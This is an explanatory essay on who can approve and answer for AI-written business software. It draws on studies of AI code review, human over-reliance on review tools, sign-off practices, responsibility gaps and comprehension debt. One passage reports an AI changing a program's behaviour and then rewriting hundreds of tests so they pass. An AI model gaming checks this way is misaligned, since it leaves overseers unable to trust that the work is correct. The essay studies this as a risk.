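The most convenient AI reviewer is the model that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family tend to miss the same faults, but adds that none of the studies it discusses had tested exactly this arrangement. Later experiments suggest that whether a model misses faults in its own code depends on the model and on what it is asked to look for.

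In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to review the security of 89 pieces of their own code, each with a mathematically proven vulnerability. The models recognized 70 of them (79 percent) as vulnerable, so a model can evidently recognize its own mistakes afterwards. Asking specifically about security may have helped, since asking a model more generally to review its changes made almost no difference in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. But every piece of code was vulnerable, so a model that called all code unsafe would have got a perfect score.

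*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Correct before review | Correct after review |
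|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT | 3 | 13 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT | GPT | 21 | 6 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT | Claude | 26 | 5 | 71.6% | 89.7% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work, it fixed 21 of its 33 failures. Claude fixed 26 of the same 33, but it was also the stronger programmer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke more solutions than it fixed, sometimes by replacing a working solution with a new one that failed. The reviewers had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged them to rewrite too much. An officer who wants a second AI's opinion would do better to ask that AI for comments than to let it rewrite the tool.

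Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also had no raw output from the same-model reviews to check their records against.

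Yang and colleagues tried combining several reviews of the same change. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and three combined reviews by the same model found 68.0 percent. If each review's misses had been independent of the others', three reviews would have found 96 percent. Combining reviews from three different models did no better, at 66.8 percent. Some findings may have been lost when an AI merged the reviews into one list, but combining probably helped so little mainly because certain bugs are hard for all of these models. Asking a single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer for a more comprehensive list worked better, at 71.3 percent, and cost slightly less than the ordinary review.

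These results are a problem for the argument in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that coding agents supersede human inspection. The paper concedes that an AI reviewer may share the writer's blind spots, and recommends approving a change only if several agents, potentially based on different models, all agree. That would help only to the extent that the agents miss different faults. It would also produce more false alarms. If each of three agents independently objected to 10 percent of sound changes, together they would block about 27 percent.

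### Relying too much on the tool

A person and a tool should find more errors together than either would alone, but only if the person keeps looking where the tool has found nothing. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues tested whether people do. They recruited 59 people online to look for nine faulty formulas in a cost estimate from the energy company Enron. Some participants had a tool that highlighted suspicious cells, which the researchers had set up to highlight four of the faults and miss the other five.

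People who used the tool found an average of 4.05 faults, compared with 5.60 for people without it. Almost everyone who used it found exactly the four highlighted faults and then stopped, despite being told in the manual that the tool might miss some.

A third group had the same tool with a more prominent warning. Before they started, they had to tick a box acknowledging that the tool detected only certain types of fault, and a message reminded them of this when they tried to finish. They found an average of 6.26 faults, significantly more than the group without the prominent warning but not significantly more than the group with no tool.

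The experiment shows that people may stop looking too soon, and that a well-placed warning can help. It does not show that such tools do more harm than good in ordinary use, because the researchers chose which faults the tool would miss. Professional developers may be affected too. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor issues, but did not help them find more serious ones or save them time.

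A warning would be less useful to the finance officer than to the people in the third group, who could go back and inspect the other formulas themselves. The officer would need someone else to inspect the rest of the code.

### What expert review costs

Careful inspection is slow. According to Panko, inspectors work best at about 100 lines of code an hour, and after about an hour they start to miss many more errors. The typical application in Deng's collection has 8,254 lines and took little more than eight days to make. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 83 hours to inspect it, and a team of three would need about 250 hours in total.

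People now make software too fast for all of it to be inspected this way. Lovable's users start 1.2 million projects a week. If one in a hundred became a tool of typical size that needed inspection, inspecting each one once would take about a million hours a week. That would require about 25,000 full-time inspectors, even if they could inspect code all day without getting tired.

AI review takes much less time. The four AI audits in Deng's study took less than 40 minutes of computing time per application. But two researchers then had to review more than six candidate findings per application, which required security expertise.

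An expert could save time by reading only the riskiest code. For the expense tool, server code would be a sensible place to start, because it contained most of the access control faults in Deng's study. But 47 percent of all the vulnerabilities in the study were in browser code or configuration files. The officer would need to know which parts the expert had read, whether or not the expert is willing to answer for the tool.

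Later changes also need review, but they are usually smaller than the first version, so they are easier for people and AI to check. Yang and colleagues recommend saving the most careful human review for changes that are large or mix several kinds of work. But the officer may not know how large a change is, because requests for a bigger button and for a new approval step can each be a single sentence.

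## Who is able to approve an AI-written tool

The finance officer now has some test results, a developer's comments on part of the server code and a list of possible faults from an AI reviewer. Someone still has to decide, under their own name, whether 40 colleagues may enter their bank details in the expense tool. The officer knows what the tool is for but can't read its code, and the developer doesn't know the expense rules.

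### More than a signature

A reviewer on GitHub can record an approval just by opening a proposed change and clicking a button. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined 121 documents, mostly the manuals and legal terms of AI coding tools, to find out what such a record proves. They argue that it proves only that someone with the authority to approve the change did so, not what that person understood. They cite Romanchuk and Bondar, who use the term "ritual review" for an approval that no longer reflects the reviewer's understanding.

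For an approval to be meaningful, the approver needs relevant evidence, the competence to judge it, time, the authority to refuse, and independence from whoever wants the tool released. European law includes some of these requirements. According to Farrag and Saber, the EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, although the Act doesn't class coding tools as high-risk. The case for the full list rests on reasoning and individual failures, not on any comparison of well-approved and badly approved tools.

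The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 shows what can happen when people make decisions without relevant evidence. Operators at the nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of who takes the blame when automated systems fail, explains that no instrument directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A manager who approves the expense tool after a demonstration makes a similar mistake. The demonstration is good evidence that colleagues can file claims, but no evidence that the server will refuse Ana's request for Ben's claim.

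Professional developers increasingly expect the author to supply the evidence. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about AI, holds that developers must deliver code with proof that it works. *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025) quotes him as saying that the real work otherwise falls to the reviewer. The officer can supply test results and the original requests to the AI. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the task description that the AI received. If the officer's requests never mentioned who may read which claim, a developer who reads them will know to check that first.

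Evidence only helps an approver who can judge it. The manager would still sign off after seeing the 20 lines of server code that fetch a claim, even though those lines contain everything needed to spot the missing ownership check. An engineer would probably notice the missing check, but might approve code that repays taxi fares without a receipt if nobody had mentioned that finance requires one.

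Even a competent reviewer with good evidence needs time. At the pace Panko recommends, one person would need 83 hours to inspect a typical vibe-coded application. Some of the developers in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, protect their time with rules. One team won't review a change of more than 500 lines, and the typical application in Deng's collection is about 16 times that long. Others make authors review their own code first or talk the reviewer through it, and the officer can do neither.

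*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which often stop to ask permission, for example to run a command that could delete data. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. These are self-reports, and some of the actions may have needed only a glance, but they suggest that people who check code carefully don't always check an agent's actions carefully.

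A reviewer also needs the power to stop a tool from being released. If the security team finds the expense tool unsafe after the officer has sent out the link, its finding is only advice. Participants in *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for using AI in software engineering, wanted consequential changes to wait for human approval, and one asked for "intentional human gates, enforced by actual governance tools". For the expense tool, the gate could be a company account on the platform from which only the approver can publish. An instruction is much weaker than such a control, as SaaStr's eleven warnings in capital letters show.

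Finally, the approver should not be the person who wants the tool released. The officer has spent several evenings on it and is tired of receiving claims by e-mail, and so has a motive to blame the test when it gives an odd result.

### Six candidates

The table applies these conditions to six candidates for approving the expense tool.

| Candidate | Can vouch for | Cannot vouch for | Condition most likely to be missing |
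|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | What the tool is for, and how it behaved in the officer's tests | Anything the officer did not try | Independence, competence to judge code |
| The officer's manager | The company's need for the tool, and its acceptance of the risks the manager knows about | Whether anyone has described the risks correctly | Relevant evidence |
| An accountant who did not build it | The expense rules and the totals | Who else can reach the data | Competence to judge code |
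| A software engineer | What the code does, in the parts the engineer read | Whether the expense rules are right | Time |
| The security team | Resistance to the attacks the team tried | Whether the totals are right | Time |
| An AI reviewer | Nothing, though it supplies evidence about likely faults | Everything, since it cannot answer for a decision | Independence, if it shares a model with the coding agent |

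The manager is the obvious choice in most companies because the manager can already say no to the officer and can weigh the hours the tool saves against the damage a leak would do. But people can only accept risks they know about. If the officer says the tool "seems secure" and the manager signs, neither knows how large a risk the company has taken.

The accountant is a better judge of whether the tool follows the rules, but should work through some claims by hand rather than rely on the AI's description of what it did. In Virk and Liu's experiments, marketing and sales professionals missed flaws that fell within their own field when they read such descriptions.

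The engineer comes closest to being able to approve the whole tool, so people may treat the engineer's signature as covering all of it. But although the engineer can see from the code that the monthly total leaves out rejected claims, only finance can say whether it should. Similarly, the security team can test whether a department head can open a subordinate's claims, but someone else has to tell them whether department heads are allowed to.

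An AI reviewer meets several of the conditions for approving a tool. The best one in Yang's test found most of the known bugs, time pressure does not affect it, and a company can configure it to block publication. Some vendors also let AI approve changes. Farrag and Saber found that the terms of Cursor, an AI coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions, while Cursor's own documentation describes a product that does the evaluation and records the result as an approval. A person only sets a risk threshold, once, before the changes exist. If a change approved this way does harm, the only person who made a decision is the one who set the threshold, and that person never saw the change. *AI-driven Software Development* recommends that people make the approval decision, especially for changes that affect security, and that AI prepare the evidence.

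### Splitting the approval by claim

Since no candidate can vouch for everything, the company can ask each to vouch for a part. For the expense tool, the record might look like this:

- *Accountant:* "I entered last March's claims, and the total matches what we paid. Rejected claims and claims from the last day of the month come out right."
- *Engineer:* "In version 14, the server checks who is asking before it shows, changes or deletes a claim. I read that code. I did not read the code for the page layout."
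- *Security team:* "We tried all six kinds of request as a stranger, a colleague and a member of finance. The server refused the ones it should."
- *Head of finance:* "We need this tool, and we accept the risks listed below."

Each statement describes what the person did, and two also show where the checking stopped. Someone investigating a leak later can find out which statement was wrong, which would not be possible with only the word "approved".

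Splitting the approval also reveals claims that nobody can sign. For example, perhaps no one at the company can say whether the tool stores account numbers safely. The company could hire someone who can, or it could remove the account numbers from the tool, since payroll already has them. Removing them is cheaper and leaves one fewer claim to approve.

The main objection is that four people have now signed and nobody answers for the whole. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, called the problem of "many hands" in 1996. When many people contribute to a system, the cause of a failure may lie far from any decision someone made. Suppose the expense tool e-mails the monthly export to a shared finance mailbox that two former temporary workers can still open. The bank details leak even though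 the totals are right, the server's checks work and all the signed statements are true. Each of the three checkers can truthfully say that the mailbox was not their part.

This objection defeats a split approval in which people sign only for their own parts. The remedy is for one person to also sign for the whole. The head of finance would state that the list covers the ways the tool could do serious harm, that each signatory was able to judge their part, and that the company accepts the remaining risk. The head of finance can do this without reading code, and would have to answer for the mailbox because the list left it out. An engineer should help draw up the list, since someone who has never heard of access control won't think to include it.

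Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A bare "approved" identifies only who is accountable. The split record also specifies what they are accountable for, but the company still has to decide who can demand an explanation. The 40 colleagues have a good claim to be included.

Signing for the whole is still harder than signing for a part, because doubts about the separate claims add up, as cell errors do in a spreadsheet. The head of finance also relies on other people's word, which may be tolerable if those people could judge what they signed. But this reliance raises the question of how far anyone can fairly be held responsible for a fault they could not have seen.

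### Blame without control

Matthias (2004) gives the best-known philosophical treatment of this question in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. For machines, the operating manual normally determines who is responsible, because it describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

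Matthias argues that machines that learn fit neither case. For example, an elevator system might adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

The expense tool differs from Matthias's elevator, which keeps changing as it runs, so no inspection could settle what it will do next. The tool has no manual, and Matthias also discusses programs that write programs, where machine-made code comes between programmers and their product. But the tool's code stays the same until someone asks for a change, so the company could remedy the officer's ignorance by paying a developer to read it. It would be unfair to blame the officer for failing to see a missing line of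 code. But the officer had control over whether to send the link, and sent it knowing that nobody had checked the code. The company also had control over its publishing rules, and it let staff publish tools without asking.

In a footnote, Matthias considers the obvious remedy of having an expert check the machine's work. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. He points out that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Vibe coding has a similar problem, because an officer with a developer at hand might never have used an AI. The parallel is only partial, because the cancer program needs an expert for every patient, while a developer can review the expense tool once and then again after each change.

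Elish worries about the opposite error, too readily blaming whoever is nearest. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The driver may well have been looking at a screen, but Elish argues that the driver had only limited control and still took most of the blame.

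The public doesn't always blame the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish thinks this was partly because the news broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Her cases are few and concern public blame, not law, but they suggest a danger in the simplest rule a company could adopt, that a manager must approve every AI-written tool. Under that rule, a manager who can't find faults in a tool could still be blamed for them.

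Green (2021), a technology policy researcher, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight required, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

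Green writes mostly about people who supervise a stream of individual decisions, often in a hurry. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him making the same point about people who review bans of Gmail accounts, who "have many cases to review". Someone who has a week to study a single tool before approving it may do better. But Green's demand for evidence applies equally here. Before a company requires a signature, it should ask what reason it has to think the signatory would catch a fault, and it has very little reason to think so of a manager who has only seen a demonstration.

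### Explaining the code, trusting its behavior or holding the organization responsible

Software professionals disagree about how much an approver must understand. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion among 22 software practitioners and researchers at a conference in Germany. The group saw a risk in accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one does not understand. The three researchers who led the discussion also describe "fly-by approval", in which people who get frequent confirmation requests from an AI start to agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

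The participants agreed that a human must always be accountable. One said, "It should never be 'the AI did it'", and another, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". They did not agree on whether that human has to understand everything. This was a single session with people from one professional community, and of the 18 who gave their background, two-thirds held academic posts. The session shows which arguments experts take seriously, but not how common each view is.

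The strictest view is that nobody should release code they cannot explain. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) says his "golden rule" for professional work is to add no code to a project unless he could explain to someone else exactly what it does. The best argument for the rule is that tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a person who can explain the code has had to think about the others too. The rule also protects people who had no say, such as the 40 colleagues. Willison does not apply it to low-stakes projects, and he advises beginners to consult someone more experienced before they share a tool.

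If the officer had to satisfy this rule personally, the company could never use the expense tool. Willison himself has found the rule hard to keep. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write for him, even in production code, and feels guilty about it. A weaker version of the rule seems defensible, in which someone at the company, not necessarily the author, should be able to explain the parts of the code that protect other people.

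Others think that good behavior is enough evidence, since people already rely on many things they cannot inspect, such as the accounting software that companies buy. Willison gives the example of an engineering team that uses another team's image-resizing service and does not read its code unless something goes wrong. One of van Heesch's participants similarly thought that not knowing how a component works inside did not reduce responsibility, provided that the component was contained and its properties could be measured from outside.

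But a company that buys accounting software has a supplier that employs people who know how the software works and can repair it, and that loses business if it fails. Other customers have already run into many of the software's faults. Willison wouldn't want a large company to adopt a customer database until at least two others had used it successfully for six months. The expense tool has one customer and no developer who knows it, and Willison points out that a coding agent has no professional reputation to protect. Software suppliers also disclaim responsibility in their terms, a practice Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability", so the difference is one of degree. Still, a customer can usually phone a supplier and reach someone who can read the code.

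Judging a tool by its behavior also works only for faults that show up in use. If the officer had made a tool that renames copies of receipt photos on the officer's own laptop, any serious mistake would soon be visible and easy to undo, so two weeks of daily use would be a good reason to trust it. Two weeks of using the expense tool would not expose a gap in its access control.

On the third view, the organization should answer for the tool, not the author. The employer, unlike the officer, decides which platforms staff may use, holds the colleagues' data and can pay for a review. Some of van Heesch's participants doubted that one person could ever answer for a very large system. One thought either the AI's supplier would have to pay for the damage or the company would have to employ enough people to oversee it. Green's proposal also places the burden on the institution.

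The weakness of this view is that an organization can explain things only through its staff. If the company is responsible but nobody in particular is, the problem of many hands returns. The company should answer to the colleagues whose data it holds, and named people inside it should answer to the company for the claims they signed. The officer would still have to tell those named people honestly that an AI wrote the code, that nobody had read it when they received it, which tests the officer ran, and that the tool holds bank details.

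The signatures, like the officer's test results, apply only to the version that those people examined.

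## How comprehension debt builds up

Suppose the four signatories approve version 14 of the expense tool in March. By June, the finance officer has asked the coding agent to require a second approver on large claims, add a category for train tickets and fix an incorrect monthly total. Each request took a few attempts, and the tool is now at version 23. The engineer who read the server code in March has seen none of the later versions and has forgotten some of version 14. Although nobody decided this should happen, the company now understands its tool less well than it did in March.

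### Where the idea comes from

In a 1985 essay, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers build a "theory" of a program as well as writing its text. People who have this theory can explain how the program corresponds to the part of the world it deals with, why each part of the code is the way it is, and how to fit in a new feature.

Naur described a team that took over a well-designed compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Despite having full documentation, the team kept proposing additions that ignored what the existing design could already do. The original programmers saw this at once. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who hold its theory disperse, even if it still runs, and that documents alone cannot revive it.

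The word "debt" comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared immature code to a loan. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) explain in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that a team that ships such code saves time now but risks nearly halting later work. In September 2025, Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, applied the metaphor to understanding. Ahmad (2026) writes in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* that by debt Gorman meant the time people will later have to spend understanding code before they can safely change it.

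In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described the same problem as "cognitive debt". Willison (2026) quotes her account of a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of its project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She wrote that they had lost "the theory of the system", a phrase that echoes Naur's.

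*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines the debt by comparing what people understand with all the code in the system, while *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) compares it with what they need to understand to do their work. The second definition suits questions of accountability better, because nobody needs to understand every line of a tool, and a team can manage if each part that matters has at least one member who understands it. Some researchers also use "cognitive debt" for the loss of a skill through disuse, but that is a different problem and doesn't apply to a finance officer who never learned to program.

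Storey later set comprehension debt beside two other debts that a team can run up separately.

| Debt | What is wrong | Example in the expense tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | Shortcuts and faults in the code make changes harder | The rule that leaves out rejected claims is in three places, so the agent has to change it three times |
| Comprehension debt | People do not understand the code well enough to change it safely | Nobody knows that there are three copies |
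| Intent debt | The reasons for a choice are lost | Nobody wrote down that claims close on the 25th because payroll runs on the 27th |

Checking the code will not reveal comprehension debt, because code can be tidy and pass all its tests while nobody understands it. Ahmad points out that the debt stays invisible until someone has a task that requires the missing understanding. A developer can still gain that understanding by reading the code, but intent debt can be permanent. The code shows that claims close on the 25th, but if the officer forgets why, reading it won't recover the reason.

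### A simple model

A small model shows how understanding can fall behind even when people read a good deal of the code. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its values. Each month, developers add *a* lines of code and come to understand a share *r* of them. They also lose a share *f* of what they understood before, because they forget it, leave the company or replace the code. If they understand U lines at the end of one month, then at the end of the next they understand

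(1 − f) × U + r × a

Understood code, U, stops growing once the monthly loss, f × U, equals the monthly gain, r × a. It therefore levels off at ra/f lines, while the total keeps growing by *a* lines a month. If developers add 1,000 lines a month, understand half of them and lose 5 percent of their existing understanding each month, understood code levels off at 0.5 × 1,000 / 0.05, or 10,000 lines.

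| Time since the start | Total lines | Lines understood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 year | 12,000 | 4,596 | 38% |
| 2 years | 24,000 | 7,080 | 30% |
| 5 years | 60,000 | 9,539 | 16% |
| 10 years | 120,000 | 9,979 | 8% |

Reading every line would only raise the amount of code the developers can understand at once from 10,000 lines to 20,000. If an agent produces 5,000 lines a month and the developers can still absorb only 500, the limit stays at 10,000 while the total grows five times as fast. Even if the tool is finished and the developers add nothing more, the amount they understand halves about every 13 or 14 months.

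The model leaves out some things that help in practice. Teams delete code, and developers relearn old code when they have to repair it. Some lines also matter far more than others. But developers mostly relearn the parts that people often change, so understanding may fade fastest in parts that nobody has touched for years, which can easily include a permission check.

For an author who cannot read code, *r* is zero. After a year at the same pace, the tool has 12,000 lines, and the officer understands none of them. But the officer still knows what the tool is for, who should see which claims and what last March's total should be. In Naur's terms, the officer has the part of the theory that concerns expenses but lacks the part that connects it to the code. The officer can also forget things from the first part, such as why claims close on the 25th.

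### What people understand of code they wrote with AI

Oertel and colleagues tested how much understanding people lose by using AI. They asked 35 people, from students to professional developers, to write one short Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot. Participants also read the description of a third task but did not write a program for it. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know about this test in advance, so they had no special reason to study the AI's code.

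| Code | Planted errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found 11 percent more of the errors in code they had written alone than in code they had written with AI, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. They also checked the code they had written alone 20 percent faster. Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 percent of the errors they found in their own programs, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted ones.

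For programs this small, the AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute of checking, though they also missed more errors. Participants who copied more of the AI's code and pasted more of the task description into the chat took longer to find each error.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a larger task and fuller delegation. They had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited the files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing at most short excerpts of it.

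The students with the agent built better games but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did only slightly better, even though it started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

Among the students with the agent, those who knew little about web programming built games that worked as well as the games of those who knew a lot, but they understood their own games less well. So a manager who watches a demonstration of a working tool learns almost nothing about whether its author understands it.

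The newsletter article *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes a similar experiment with 69 people. Each did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the code. AI raised the median completeness of the work from 35 to 84 out of 100, but nearly halved the odds of a correct answer. The drop was significant only for open questions, the kind an employer will ask after a leak, such as why the participant had written the code in a certain way.

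People also seem to feel less responsible for code written with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 45 percent of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81 percent for students who had used Google.

### Why the results differ

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without AI. Those who used AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Anthropic reported that the gap was widest on questions about debugging. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the developers without AI ran into more errors as they worked, which apparently helped them learn.

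How developers used the AI may matter as much as whether they used it. Osmani notes that those who left the coding to the AI scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65 percent. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only the average effect of AI rests on random assignment. Developers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger to begin with.

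*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of comprehension with AI use. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to an unfamiliar web application without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the application hardly changed. Because Copilot always came second, the students had already spent half an hour with the code. That familiarity should have raised their scores, so it could have hidden a loss. The students who understood the code best went back to look at what they had just written 4.7 times as often as those who understood it least.

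In a study of 21 people, summarized by Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. But participants who let the AI lead did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Oertel's and Balepur's participants answered questions about code they had just produced, and people who write a program by hand learn a lot about it. In Qiao's experiment, other people had written most of the application, so writing by hand gave the students less of an advantage. With only 15 or 21 participants, an experiment can also easily miss a moderate loss. Together, the studies suggest that AI usually lowers *r*, by an amount that depends on the size of the task and how much of the thinking people hand over to it.

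Nearly all of these people could program. Their understanding fell from a level the finance officer never had, so the percentages do not apply to him or her. None of the experiments tested whether people who cannot read code remember what they asked for and why, which is the part of the theory such authors have.

### Repairs, departures and changes nobody can judge

Ahmad's study shows the debt coming due over a longer period. At Karlstad University in Sweden, 207 students worked in teams for eight weeks on an application for tracking mood and exercise, and wrote 621 diary entries. The students could use AI as they liked. Ahmad found four habits that built up comprehension debt:

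- They accepted code without knowing why it worked.
- They gave the AI an isolated piece of the program, then struggled to fit its answer into the rest.
- They relied on the AI so much that they stopped reading documentation and tracing errors themselves.
- They did not notice wrong answers, because they lacked the knowledge to check them.

Other students reduced the debt by asking the AI for explanations or by rewriting its code in their own way before using it. The diaries are self-reports, and Ahmad does not measure how common each habit was.

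One student used AI-written code that worked well at first, but when the student later wanted to change it, even the "simplest syntax of language" was hard to follow. The officer would have this difficulty from the first day.

Many teams deal with the problem by having the AI fix the code it wrote. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that when a bug appears in code nobody understands, the team asks the AI to analyze and fix it, then runs regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Lyu and colleagues say that this works around the debt without reducing it. The practice got the lowest rating of the 12 in the survey, with 53.9 percent calling it effective.

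Repairs can also make the code harder to understand. The interviewees found that agents tend to add new code around the old instead of reorganizing it. One had seen the same thousand lines in two places, next to an unused function. In the expense tool, an agent might correct two of the three copies of the rule about rejected claims. The total on the screen would then be right, and the officer would think the problem was fixed, but the monthly export would still be wrong.

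Regression tests would catch this only if one of them covered the export. Osmani describes another problem, in which an AI changes a program's behavior and then updates hundreds of tests to match. All the tests pass, but someone still has to know whether the old behavior was there for a reason. The officer's own tests are safer in this respect because the agent cannot change them.

It is less clear whether people notice the debt as it grows. Osmani thinks it mostly builds up without anyone deciding to let it, but some of Lyu's interviewees took it on knowingly. One spoke of a "landmine" in the AI's code that might eventually explode, but felt they had no choice but to carry on. Willison says he got lost in some of his projects after adding whole features without reviewing the code, and each new feature became harder to reason about. The officer knows they cannot read the code, but cannot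 tell which parts are dangerous.

The debt grows suddenly when the author leaves. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners. One source compares a senior engineer's departure with the end of an AI session. The engineer's knowledge survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, but whatever the AI worked out is lost unless someone saved it. When the finance officer leaves, the company loses the officer's knowledge as well as anything the AI worked out that wasn't saved. A handover helps, but it can pass on only what the officer knows.

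Suppose the officer's successor wants claims above €500 to go to the head of finance. The agent reports that it has changed 14 files and that everything works. The successor can file a claim for €501 and see where it goes, but does not know about an exception that let two department heads see each other's claims while one was on leave, or that it was meant to end in the spring. Nobody can say whether the new version keeps the exception or whether it should.

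Expense rules change, and so do the outside services the tool depends on, so the successor may not be able to leave the code alone. The practitioners in Tavantzis's review describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and a repair that should take ten minutes but takes four hours because nobody understands the system. These accounts come from people who chose to write about the problem. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies, so the review does not show how often such things happen.

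### Having to explain code before using it

One proposed remedy is to require authors to explain the AI's code before they can use it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this on 78 novices. All of them could write a loop and define a function in JavaScript, but none had worked professionally with React. They had 90 minutes to build a React application that lets students sign up for courses.

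One group of 26 coded by hand, and another used AI without restrictions. In the third group, whenever the AI offered a substantial piece of code, a box appeared where the participant had to explain how the code worked. A second AI model graded the explanation from 1 to 5. Participants could use the code only if they scored at least 3, which required explaining cause and effect. If they failed, they got guiding questions and tried again.

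Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each application. The fault was a missing instruction to wait for the database, so a course appeared on the student's list but vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair it.

| Group | Average score of the first version | Failed to repair the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coded by hand | 65% | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| AI without restrictions | 92% | 20 of 26 (77%) |
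| AI with required explanations | 89% | 10 of 26 (38%) |

The paper gives the last failure rate as 39 percent, but 10 of 26 is closer to 38. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two AI groups. The explanations took a median of about 14 minutes, but the group that gave them still finished well before the people who coded by hand.

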